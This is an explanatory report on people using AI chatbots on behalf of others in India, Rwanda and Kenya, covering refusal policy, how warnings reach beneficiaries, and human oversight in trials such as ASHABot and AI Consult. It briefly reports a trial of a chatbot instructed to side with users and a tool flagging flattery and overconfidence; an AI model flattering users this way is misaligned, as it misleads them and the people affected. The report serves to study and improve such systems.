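A helper would create two problems for this arrangement. First, the call centre has only the number of the phone that was used, so a return call could reach someone other than the person in trouble. If a woman asked about violence at home on her brother-in-law's phone, he could be the one who answers. Staff should find out who has answered and whether it is safe to talk before they mention the subject. Second, a beneficiary with no phone can't easily ring the call centre herself, so she may need a place to visit or a person to ask for.

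Some recipients may have needed a helper because of the chatbot's limits. GiveDirectly found that support for Kinyarwanda, the local language, was inconsistent, and that voice features were often slow and unreliable, although many people with low literacy depended on voice notes. Recipients who asked through someone else would have lost the privacy that many of them valued. For example, one person asked how many neighbours to be cautious about, which would be awkward to ask if a neighbour were helping.

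The pilot looked at whether people could use the chatbot and what they used it for. It gives no figures on how often the redirection caught a real danger or blocked a harmless question.

### Whether the model should believe the helper

Most people who say they are asking for a neighbour probably are. The model can't check this, and suspicion would achieve little, because someone who is lying can type "I" instead of "my neighbour". A model that is stricter about third-person questions therefore mainly penalises honest helpers. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and has a reasonable innocent reading.

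A user can easily make a false claim, such as "I am a nurse", to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. OpenAI used this argument in its rule on political persuasion. A user may ask the model to change his own mind about a candidate, but the model should not tailor its arguments to him, because then anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target.

The harm a liar could do with the answer matters more. Suppose a share *q* of requests of some kind come from liars, answering an honest helper does an amount of good *B* for the person being helped, and answering a liar does an amount of harm *H*. Answering does more good than harm on average when (1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, or equivalently when *H*/*B* < (1 − *q*)/*q*. If one request in 100 comes from a liar, the model should answer unless answering a liar does more than 99 times as much harm as answering an honest helper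 does good.

Farida's question passes easily because the dose is on the packet, so a liar would learn almost nothing from the answer. A request for a sedative that a neighbour wouldn't taste in her tea fails because the harm is large and *q* is high, since few honest helpers would ask. There seem to be no published estimates of *q* for helpers, but a precise one is rarely necessary because most everyday questions are far from the threshold.

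A chatbot should defer to users partly because some choices are theirs to make, as well as because they may be honest. An adult with diabetes may decide to fast for religious reasons, knowing the risks, and a chatbot should help him do it as safely as possible. If a user instead writes about his diabetic mother, "My mother wants to fast and she knows the risks", he may be telling the truth, but the choice is hers and the chatbot has only his word that she has made it. The chatbot should still help, because she may fast anyway. It should give the same safety advice, address it to her, and include the warning signs that mean she should stop fasting.

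Deployers can make some claims harder to fake. A clinic that registers its health workers and gives each one an account has much better evidence of a user's role than a typed claim, although the account doesn't prove that a worker is acting for her patient. No such register exists for nephews or shopkeepers, so the sensible policy is to give them the information the model would give any stranger, and to leave checks on payments, records and medicines to the bank, clinic or pharmacy that acts on the request.

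### Testing with matched questions

A reviewer can test whether a model treats helpers differently by writing 50 ordinary questions and asking each one for oneself, for a neighbour, for a health worker's patient, and through a real helper's translation. Each version should start a new conversation, and the facts should stay the same except in the translated version, where lost details are part of the test. If the model refuses seven questions only in the neighbour version and none only in the first-person version, chance alone would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time. The set also needs some requests that the model ought to refuse, because otherwise a model that answers everything would pass.

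Software that counts refusals can be unreliable outside English. Azime and colleagues trained a refusal detector that scored above 90% F1 in English and the African languages tested, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. Someone who speaks the language should still read a sample of the replies and separate real refusals from garbled ones.

The reviewer should record the date and model version, and repeat the test whenever the model or its rules change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

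The reviewer can ask a helper to pass each correct refusal on to the beneficiary, then speak to the beneficiary alone. The beneficiary should be able to say roughly why the chatbot didn't answer and where to go instead.

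## Checking whether warnings reach the person at risk

When a chatbot answers, a warning is often the last safeguard before someone acts on the answer. Some warnings are about the system, such as a line under the chat box saying the chatbot can make mistakes. Others are about the subject, such as advice to avoid alcohol with a medicine or to go to hospital if a fever lasts three days. When someone uses the chatbot for another person, these warnings appear on the helper's screen, and the person being helped usually learns of them only if the helper tells her.

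### From the screen to the beneficiary

Researchers who study warnings often use Wogalter and colleagues' communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model. It follows a warning from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label, to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it and be willing to act on it. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* describes how a "bottleneck" at any stage can block the warning or mislead the receiver.

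C-HIP normally ends with one receiver. When a helper operates the system, the helper is a receiver who then becomes a source, so the warning has more steps to get through:

1. The system shows the warning.
2. The helper notices it.
3. The helper understands it.
4. The helper passes it on.
5. The beneficiary understands what the helper said.
6. She acts on it.

*What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of messages after the Boston Marathon bombing, says that disaster researchers study how people make sense of warnings together. Someone who misses a message about a disaster may hear the news from a neighbour or the radio, but a beneficiary may have no way of learning that her tablets don't mix with alcohol unless the user tells her.

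An example with invented figures shows how much the extra steps can matter. Suppose 60% of operators notice a warning, and 70% of people who are told about a risk understand it. If the operators use the chatbot for themselves, 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of them end up warned. If they are helpers, and 40% of those who notice the warning pass it on accurately, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 16.8% of beneficiaries end up warned. The 40% excludes helpers who misunderstand the warning as well as those who leave it out.

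| Change to the example | Beneficiaries warned |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Everyone who is told understands | 24% |
| Every helper notices the warning | 28% |
| 80% of helpers who notice it pass it on | 33.6% |

Even if a deployer made sure every operator saw the warning, 72% of beneficiaries would still not be warned. The deployer's tests might show excellent results, because they would probably measure whether the operator saw it.

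The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that a helper who is good at noticing warnings is no better or worse than others at passing them on. This is often false. Suppose half the helpers are careful, and 90% of them notice the warning, 60% of those pass it on, and 90% of the people they tell understand it. For the other half, the figures are 30%, 20% and 50%. The averages are still 60%, 40% and 70%, but 25.8% of beneficiaries are warned instead of 16.8%. The share is 48.6% among the careful helpers' beneficiaries and 3% among the others'.

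The error can also go the other way. Helpers may notice alarming warnings more often but hold them back to avoid frightening someone. Suppose serious and routine warnings are equally common, and beneficiaries understand 70% of the warnings passed on to them. If helpers notice 90% of serious warnings and pass on 20% of those, but notice 30% of routine ones and pass on 60% of those, then 12.6% of beneficiaries are warned. A reviewer can avoid both errors by following the same warnings through every step, instead of measuring each step with different people and multiplying the averages.

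### What warnings the answers contain

Two studies seem to disagree about how often medical answers carry a warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions. It found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. But *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients, and found that 97% of the 908 answers said the person should consult a medical professional.

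The two teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a doctor or is not qualified to give medical advice, and deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor, which Reis and colleagues counted. Models have largely stopped describing their own limits, but they still advise people to see a professional. For a beneficiary, that advice is probably the better of the two to keep, because it tells her what to do.

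But it matters how the helper passes the advice on. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent symptoms. One answer might recommend seeing a doctor if the pain persists, while another recommends going to an emergency department now. A helper who reports both as "it says to see a doctor" leaves out the urgency, which could save someone's life. If nearly every answer mentions a doctor, helpers may also get used to skipping that line.

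Newer models also vary their warnings according to who seems to be asking. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental-health cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They asked 41 models five questions about each and collected 35,055 answers.

| Who seems to be asking | Answers advising a professional | Answers with a "not a doctor" disclaimer |
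|---|---|---|
| Carer or patient | 95% | 14% |
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |

The carer in these cases is much like a helper. One version begins with a man whose wife has been "really down" for about four months. Reassuringly, models advised carers to find a professional as often as they advised patients to. Disclaimers depended much more on the model. Of the 41 models, 21 included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

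If a deployer tells a chatbot that a community health worker is typing, the model may drop advice that a doctor doesn't need but a patient does. Claude Opus 4.5 advised seeing a professional in 86% of its answers to patients and 18% of its answers to clinicians. These counts are rough, since human coders often disagreed about whether an answer gave that advice. Applying them to health workers is also an inference, because the clinician's messages were in clipped medical shorthand and the models may have been responding to the style. If so, a model might treat a health worker who types in everyday Hindi like a relative. A reviewer can check a particular chatbot by asking it the same questions with and without the instruction about health workers.

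Chatbots may also give fewer warnings when the question includes a photograph. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested chatbots on low back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions carried a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions with images, though there were only 50 of the latter. Still, a helper who can't describe a rash or read the name on a strip of tablets may well send a picture.

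### Whether readers act on a warning

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent trials. Its 2,610 participants were asked to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a banner adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or a banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

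The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The results can't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that a deployer should not take lower trust as proof that a warning protects anyone. The researchers also did not collect responses from the people on the other side of these conflicts, who could be affected by the advice but did not see the label.

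More specific warnings, attached to the answers they concern, might do better. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Nudges*, a study released in September. They built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a model from another company, which looks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence, flattery and reliance on the chatbot for medical advice. A small label then appears under the answer. Clicking it opens an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant words.

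The 45 participants lived in the United States and used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week, the extension checked their conversations and flagged about 43% of answers, but showed no warnings. In the second week, it flagged about 44% and showed the warnings. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. Of the warnings that participants rated, they marked 67% as helpful.

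Participants' behaviour changed much less. The researchers counted the requests for sources, fact-checks, challenges and corrections that people typed after a flagged answer. These followed 8.7% of flagged answers when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may have checked some answers elsewhere, where the extension couldn't record it. The study also had no separate control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have affected the result.

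The label "No issues detected" reassured some participants. One said it "makes me trust the information more", although the label meant only that the checking model had found none of the problems on its list. A helper could easily pass the label on as "the computer checked it and it's fine", which would leave the beneficiary more confident than they would have been without the safety tool.

Warnings sometimes work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people learned beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. Nearly everyone, including 98% of those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI, so the new information was probably the chatbot's purpose. A warning that names one medicine and one danger may likewise work better than a general reminder because it tells people something new, though this trial did not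 test that.

None of these trials measured what anyone other than the reader learned or did, and the studies of medical answers examined only text. There seem to be no published figures for how often helpers pass on a warning from an AI system. The 40% in the example could therefore be far too high or too low.

People can lose much of what a model could tell them even when they ask for themselves. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases when researchers gave them the full case, but people using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources of their choice. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so newer ones may do better. When a helper asks for someone else, the helper can also leave things out, both when describing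 the symptoms and when reporting the answer.

### How a caution changes on the way

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) records what health workers (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan say when someone asks them about a risk. The researchers arranged scripted phone calls between 20 ASHAs and an actor posing as a woman seeking family-planning advice. The ASHAs did not know the call was part of a study until it ended, when the researchers asked for their consent.

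Some ASHAs denied risks they knew about. When the caller mentioned reports that a contraceptive injection disturbed periods, a common concern with it, one ASHA told her twice that there was no problem. The same ASHA told the caller, who had a nine-month-old baby, that another pregnancy would do no harm. In her interview afterwards, she correctly explained the dangers of having children too close together, so a test of her knowledge would have given the wrong impression of the advice she gave.

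ASHAs also gave recovery times after sterilisation ranging from eight days to two months, and none said she was unsure. Health workers can exaggerate risks too. One ASHA described persuading women to be sterilised partly by telling them that contraceptive pills could damage the uterus. ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, but the study doesn't show that this was her reason.

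Applying this to AI warnings is an inference, because the ASHAs were speaking from memory to a stranger, not relaying a chatbot's answer. They might give warnings more accurately if they had the text in front of them and were talking to a patient they had known for years. But the calls show how a well-meaning helper can turn "this sometimes causes irregular bleeding" into "there is no problem".

Speech, translation and summary tools can drop a caution before it reaches the helper. The effects below follow from how these tools work, and they need testing in each system.

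When a phone reads a chatbot's message aloud, it usually reads only the answer, so the listener may never hear the banner above the chat or the line beneath it. Bold type, colours and highlighting are also lost. A caution at the end of a long answer is especially easy to lose because the helper may stop the audio once the main question has been answered. The listener can't glance back at a sentence she missed, and she may not want to ask for the whole message again. But a spoken caution reaches her in the system's own words, provided she understands the language and is close enough to hear.

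Translation can change the strength of a warning. "You should not take this if you may be pregnant" contains a negative, a condition and an uncertainty, and losing any of them changes the advice. A translator may choose a formal medical word that neither the helper nor the beneficiary uses. Sometimes the app translates only the answer and leaves the warning around it in English. A deployer can check the translation by having someone who hasn't seen the original translate it back.

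Summaries tend to keep the recommendation and drop its conditions. In the *Curbside Chatbots* study, models mentioned one of three sedatives for anxiety in 541 answers, and 539 of those included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. That is a good record for the written answers, but if the helper asks for the answer in one sentence or remembers only the drug's name, the beneficiary may hear only "it says there is a tablet for worry".

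### Explanations that health workers misread

An explanation of how an AI system reached its answer can act as a kind of warning, because it may help the operator notice a wrong answer. Earlier research in India found that it could do the opposite. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh a mocked-up app for diagnosing jaundice in newborn babies. The health workers photographed a doll the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then showed a result the researchers had chosen in advance, and two pictures of a baby marked to show which parts of the body had influenced the result.

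Most of the health workers took the result as definite. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the app contradicted their judgement, some doubted themselves instead of the app. They read the marked areas as the parts of the body that had jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Only one of the 35 could make good use of the colour scale. The app was not analysing the photograph, but the explanations mostly increased the workers' trust in it.

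The health workers still wanted explanations, partly to show parents that the result wasn't arbitrary and that the baby needed a doctor. This makes a misreading more serious, because a health worker might pass it on to parents, telling them that the jaundice is only in the baby's chest. Another risk is that a health worker might understand a warning but hold it back. One worried that "explaining too much would cause the villagers to worry or panic".

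A second study from 2024, *Explorable Explainable AI* by Solano-Kamaiko, Mishra and colleagues, had more encouraging results. Health workers in rural India used a mock-up that predicted child malnutrition and explained its predictions through interactive visual cues and text. The explanations gave the workers a more nuanced understanding of AI and made them better able to contest its decisions. The design of an explanation therefore matters, but the study did not examine what the workers then told families.

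Research has since moved on to language models, and overreliance is still a problem. According to Sehgal and colleagues, a later study by Wadhwa and colleagues found that ASHAs preferred chatbot answers that told a story, but accepted them uncritically in highly ambiguous situations. Health workers in the Rajasthan chatbot trial also relied on the chatbot's answers despite being cautioned. A story might be easier for a helper to retell than a list of facts, but helpers could also be less likely to question it.

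### When warning the helper is enough

US drug law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor is trained to understand the warning, knows something about the patient, and owes her a professional duty. The patient normally can't get the drug unless a doctor has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

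American courts have made exceptions when nobody was doing that job. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby in Texas had developed polio after receiving an oral vaccine at a public clinic, with no doctor involved. The nurse had read the warning in the package but had not passed it on to the mother, because nurses there did not usually do so. A federal appeals court held that the package warning was not enough and that the manufacturer had to warn the people receiving the vaccine or make sure that the health department did.

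The doctrine is about product liability in the United States and doesn't govern a chatbot in Rajasthan, but its reasoning is useful for judging a helper. A nephew may know his aunt well and want the best for her, but not know which of her tablets matters. A shopkeeper may have no medical training and no duty to her, and may also be selling the tablets. An ASHA has an official role and two to four weeks of training, which puts her nearer to the nurse in the Texas clinic than to a doctor. None of them controls access to the advice the way a doctor controls a prescription, since the aunt could ask somebody else.

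Whether a warning needs to reach the beneficiary also depends on who has to act on it and when. Only the helper needs to act on some warnings, such as "Don't type in her identity number" or "Check this price before you pay," and he can do so while he is holding the phone. If he does, the beneficiary is protected even if she never hears the warning.

Other warnings are useless unless they reach the beneficiary. If a medicine can cause a dangerous rash, the woman taking it needs to know what to look for when the health worker is away in another village. She also needs to know the risks when there is a choice to make. A small risk of side effects might be acceptable to one woman and not to another, so a helper who decides for her is also judging how much that risk matters to her.

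A deployer can rely on warning the helper when the helper can prevent the harm himself. It can also rely on a trained health worker to explain a risk if it has checked that she does so. It should not assume that a nephew or shopkeeper will explain the risk just because the warning appeared on his screen.

### When the helper improves the warning

Helpers can improve things. An ASHA in the *We Are Tired of Explaining* study described several contraceptive methods to the caller, explained why a gap between births helps the mother recover, offered to stay in touch, and said she would speak to the mother-in-law if more worries came up. A chatbot could have given the same facts, but it would not have gone to speak to the mother-in-law.

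A good helper can also make a warning specific. "Avoid taking this on an empty stomach" may mean little on a screen, but a daughter who knows that her mother skips breakfast can say, "Take it after lunch, not when you get up." If her mother looks puzzled, she can explain it another way. She might also notice that the warning doesn't apply and keep her mother from stopping a medicine she needs.

If, again using invented figures, 60% of helpers notice a warning, 90% of those pass it on, and 90% of the people they tell understand it, then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6% of beneficiaries are warned, compared with 42% of people who read the screen themselves. A written warning would not reach a woman who can't read unless she had a helper, so the baseline for her is zero, and even 16.8% is an improvement.

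This is a strong argument for keeping helpers involved, but it depends on their skill. Even if seven of the 20 ASHAs were excellent, the average would not show which women had a helper who said there was no problem. Deployers should find out what particular groups of helpers do before assuming they make warnings clearer.

### Measuring each step

A reviewer can track one warning from helper to beneficiary in real pairs, using an invented illness so that nobody acts on the advice. The test answer should contain one specific caution, such as "stop the tablets and go to the clinic if your eyes turn yellow". With both people's permission, the reviewer records their conversation and then speaks to each of them alone.

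The helper's interview shows whether he noticed and understood the caution, and the recording shows what he passed on. The beneficiary's interview shows what reached her. Asking her "What would make you stop taking the tablets, and what would you do then?" is better than asking "Did it give you a warning?", because people tend to say yes to the second question. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of participants who saw no AI label said they had seen one. A few test answers without any caution will show how often people in this setting report one anyway.

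Suppose that in 50 sessions, 30 helpers notice the warning, 12 of them pass it on accurately, and 8 beneficiaries understand it. The warning has then reached 16% of beneficiaries, although with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The counts still show where the warning was lost. It failed to reach 20 beneficiaries because the helper did not notice it, 18 because the helper did not pass it on accurately, and 4 because they did not understand the helper. If the reviewer had checked only whether helpers noticed the warning on screen, it would have appeared to reach 60% of beneficiaries.

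The sessions should include embarrassing or frightening cautions, because a helper is most likely to soften these. In some sessions the phone should read the answer aloud, and in others the helper should translate it. It is harder to test whether the beneficiary acts on the warning when the illness is invented, but asking what would stop her from going to the clinic can reveal obstacles that no wording on the screen will remove, such as the bus fare or a husband who would refuse.

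## Checking human oversight when the user is not the person affected

If a wrong answer gets past the refusals and warnings, human oversight is the remaining protection. In intermediated use, the operator might check the answer before passing it on, an expert such as a nurse might review it, or the deployer's staff might read logs of past conversations. Usually only the operator has met the beneficiary.

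| Overseer | What they can see | What they usually can't see | When they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The beneficiary, the question and the answer | Whether the answer is correct | Before the beneficiary hears it |
| Expert | The question as the operator asked it | The beneficiary, and anything the operator left out | Minutes to days later |
| Deployer | The questions and answers in the logs | What the operator told the beneficiary, and what she did next | Usually the next day or later |

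Suppose a health worker visits a woman who is seven months pregnant and types, "What can a woman take for back pain?" The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, which doctors advise against late in pregnancy. The health worker, who can see that the woman is pregnant, may not know this. A nurse who reviews the exchange would know it but can't tell from the text that the woman is pregnant, and neither can staff reading the logs the next day. Adding more reviewers would not help, because they would all see the same incomplete question.

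### The ASHABot trial in Rajasthan

ASHABot, the WhatsApp chatbot from the Rajasthan trial, had all three kinds of overseer. Ramjee and colleagues tested it for 107 days between May and August 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives have 18 months of training and supervise the ASHAs. The chatbot searched government guidelines and ASHA handbooks, and GPT-4 wrote an answer in Hindi from what it found.

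Before the trial, Khushi Baby's field workers asked it 374 test questions. It gave 273 accurate and complete answers, 17 accurate but incomplete ones and nine wrong ones, and replied "I don't know" to the other 75. Three of the nine mistakes came from discrepancies in the government's documents, such as inconsistent doses.

During the trial, an "I don't know" reply started the expert review. ASHABot asked several nurse-midwives whether they would take the question, and those who accepted could reply by text or voice. The language model compared their replies and sent the most common answer to the health worker. If the replies were tied, or fewer than three were relevant, ASHABot asked more nurse-midwives. The researchers wanted a majority because one nurse-midwife might easily be wrong.

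| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from health workers | 1,612 |
| "I don't know" replies | 264 |
| Requests sent to nurse-midwives | 6,915 |
| Requests they accepted | 1,491 |
| Questions that reached a consensus | 19 |
| Average time until the health worker got the consensus answer | 58.6 hours |

The nurse-midwives accepted 22% of the requests, and 7% of the unanswered questions reached a consensus. By the time one did, the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the one from ASHABot. The system sent about 26 requests for each question although there were only 15 nurse-midwives, so some of them must have received more than one request for the same question.

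ASHABot sent nurse-midwives only the questions it could not answer, so the most dangerous answers, its confident mistakes, went straight to the health worker. Faster replies from the nurse-midwives would not have caught them. In the earlier test, 3% of the answers it gave were wrong. At that rate, about 40 of its 1,348 answers to clinical questions during the trial would have been wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the health workers' questions differed from the test questions, and two doctors who checked other samples scored the chatbot's accuracy at 94% and 85%.

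### Why the nurse-midwives did not answer

The researchers interviewed 10 of the nurse-midwives. Most saw no financial or other incentive to take part, and some felt overwhelmed by the number of requests. Some thought the questions were too basic for experienced ASHAs. The ASHAs had turned to the chatbot partly because they feared this reaction.

Other nurse-midwives worried about leaving a record of what they didn't know. ASHABot passed on their answers anonymously, but one still feared that "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer". Most ignored a question they couldn't answer instead of saying so. The deployer therefore couldn't tell whether a nurse-midwife who didn't reply was busy or didn't know the answer.

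Many questions also lacked a necessary fact. Some health workers asked about a dose without saying whether the patient was the mother or her newborn. Another asked how long pregnant women can safely walk, and a nurse-midwife didn't reply because the answer depends on the pregnancy. She couldn't ask for more detail because she and the health worker had no way to exchange messages through ASHABot. A majority vote would not have helped, since three people who don't know which patient the question is about can agree on the wrong dose.

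Speech recognition also caused confusion when it transcribed BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC". A nurse-midwife skipped the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she had never heard of. ASHABot attached the original recording, but nurse-midwives were often reluctant to play it in public.

### The health workers checked less over time

A field worker gave the ASHAs about 15 minutes of training. He warned them that the chatbot could be wrong and told them to report mistakes and ask their nurse-midwife if they were unsure. At first they tested it with questions they could already answer, and sometimes compared its replies with handbooks or asked a doctor. The answers kept matching, so they gradually stopped checking. The chatbot's "I don't know" replies also increased their trust, because the ASHAs took these as a sign that it answered only when it was right.

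This was a reasonable way to learn how reliable the chatbot usually was, but it gave them little protection against rare mistakes. If 3% of answers are wrong, someone who checks 20 of them has a 54% chance of finding no mistakes. They also tested it on the questions where they least needed help.

Two women in a health worker's village were afraid that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. ASHABot told the health worker that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. She explained this to the women that evening and showed them the answer, and both came for the injection the next morning. The answer was right about permanent infertility, but fertility can take many months to return after the last injection. The part of the answer that the health worker recalled did not mention this delay, which matters to a woman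 who wants a baby soon.

The same health worker asked how to protect newborns from a heatwave and played the spoken answer to 16 or 17 colleagues. An ASHA serves about 1,000 people, so the answer could have influenced advice in villages with about 17,000 inhabitants, though the logs would have recorded only one question from one user.

Another health worker accidentally swapped the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She asked ASHABot and got the answer that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She told the researchers that she then relaxed, and that she would otherwise have visited the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. The advice may have been correct, but because it reassured her, she didn't make visits at which she would have seen the babies. The study doesn't report whether she told their parents.

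Overseers can also reject a correct answer. The most active user believed that people should take iron tablets at night after food. ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, so she asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues say the chatbot was right. The mistake was probably minor, because food reduces the absorption of iron but also makes the tablets easier on the stomach. Her other disagreement with ASHABot could have mattered more. It correctly told her that an ASHA's duties include helping victims of violence to get medical care, counselling and legal aid. She thought her job covered only health and did not look into it further.

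Health workers reported only these two disagreements with the chatbot in the interviews, and the chatbot was right both times, so there is no reported case of a health worker catching a wrong answer. There may have been few mistakes to catch, but the estimate of 40 suggests that some went unnoticed.

The study can't settle this because the researchers interviewed 18 health workers and 10 nurse-midwives but no beneficiaries. They also chose the more active users, who were probably more satisfied than the rest. When polled, health workers rated 96% of the answers helpful, but a helpful answer may not be correct, and the women they visited might have judged the answers differently.

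### Monitoring can discourage questions

The researchers and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the conversations during the trial but did not share them with the health workers' supervisors. Some health workers still suspected that someone was watching. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that a leak would harm the woman's family, and the woman probably never knew that the health worker had wanted to ask.

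A deployer should tell helpers who reads the logs and why. It should also not conclude that violence is rare in a village just because nobody has asked about it.

### What changed after the trial

ASHABot has since grown to about 5,000 health workers, according to *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with developers and experts from eight AI projects. Experts on the ASHABot team now receive the day's conversations by email and ask the developers to fix errors. Reading these logs helped them discover, for example, that the chatbot had no information about a new Rajasthan scheme for families with a baby girl. The team has also added training, which it first assumed WhatsApp users would not need.

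Expert review remained slow. Health workers usually needed an answer while with a patient, and some left the patient without guidance because the local experts replied too late. At the rate seen among the 20 health workers in the trial, 5,000 would produce about 600 unanswered questions a day. Dennison and colleagues describe how the system works but do not report how often its answers are wrong or what happened to patients.

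Two other projects in the study arranged expert review differently. CataractBot, which answers questions from patients having eye surgery in India, sends unanswered questions to the patient's own doctor. The patients know they will have to wait, and the doctor already knows who is asking. PROMPTS, a text-message service for about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, employs staff to reply. A classifier estimates how urgent each message is, and medical questions go to the staff instead of the language model. Both arrangements suit urgent or personal questions better than asking busy nurse-midwives to volunteer does, but they need doctors or paid staff that a small charity may not have.

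### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers study for three years and then work under supervision for a year. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, checks their decisions instead of answering their questions. When an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the notes in the background. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has optional advice. A red alert means it found a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

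A clinical officer examines the patient and makes a decision before seeing the model's advice, and so can compare the two, whereas an ASHA gets an answer and has to work out whether it is wrong. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician called Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch a child's possible heart defect. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She could act on the alert because the child was with her and she had the authority to refer him.

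Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe Penda's own audit of an earlier version of the tool and a large study of the current one. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, checked records from July to September 2024, when the earlier version was in use. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then reported a randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which came out in June 2026, according to Epocrates.

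| Evaluation | Who judged the results | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit, earlier version | Penda's quality team | 100 cases | No unsafe advice |
| Safety review, earlier version | Physicians reading records | 1,469 records | Actively harmful advice in 7.8% |
| Comparison of clinicians with and without the tool, 2025 | 108 physicians reading notes | 5,666 of 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
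| Randomised trial, 2025 | Six family physicians, using follow-up calls and clinical information | 9,691 patients | No significant change in treatment failure |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two results. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 100 would have contained no harmful advice. Penda's team and the outside physicians probably judged harm by different standards, so a deployer should not rely only on its own staff to judge its system.

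In the 2025 comparison, Penda also recorded for each visit whether the last alert in any category was still red, which suggested that the clinician had missed or rejected the advice. In the first month this happened in 35–40% of visits, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

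Treatment errors were common even when the final treatment alert was green. Physicians found them in 34% of those visits, compared with 68% of visits where the alert was red. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

The randomised trial measured treatment failure, which included patients coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations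 and deaths to the tool.

### What training and a duty of care change

Clinical officers can probably oversee the tool better than an ASHA with a few weeks of training, and the gap is probably wider for a nephew. Clinical officers can examine the patient, order a test and recognise advice that doesn't fit. They are also registered professionals responsible for the treatment, and they work for an organisation that can coach them and call their patients. But no study has given the same tool to ASHAs and clinical officers, so nobody has measured how much of the difference is due to training.

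Training doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a mistake. In the safety review, the earlier version gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Clinicians often ignored good advice too. In the randomised trial, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their decision was unjustified in 72% of cases.

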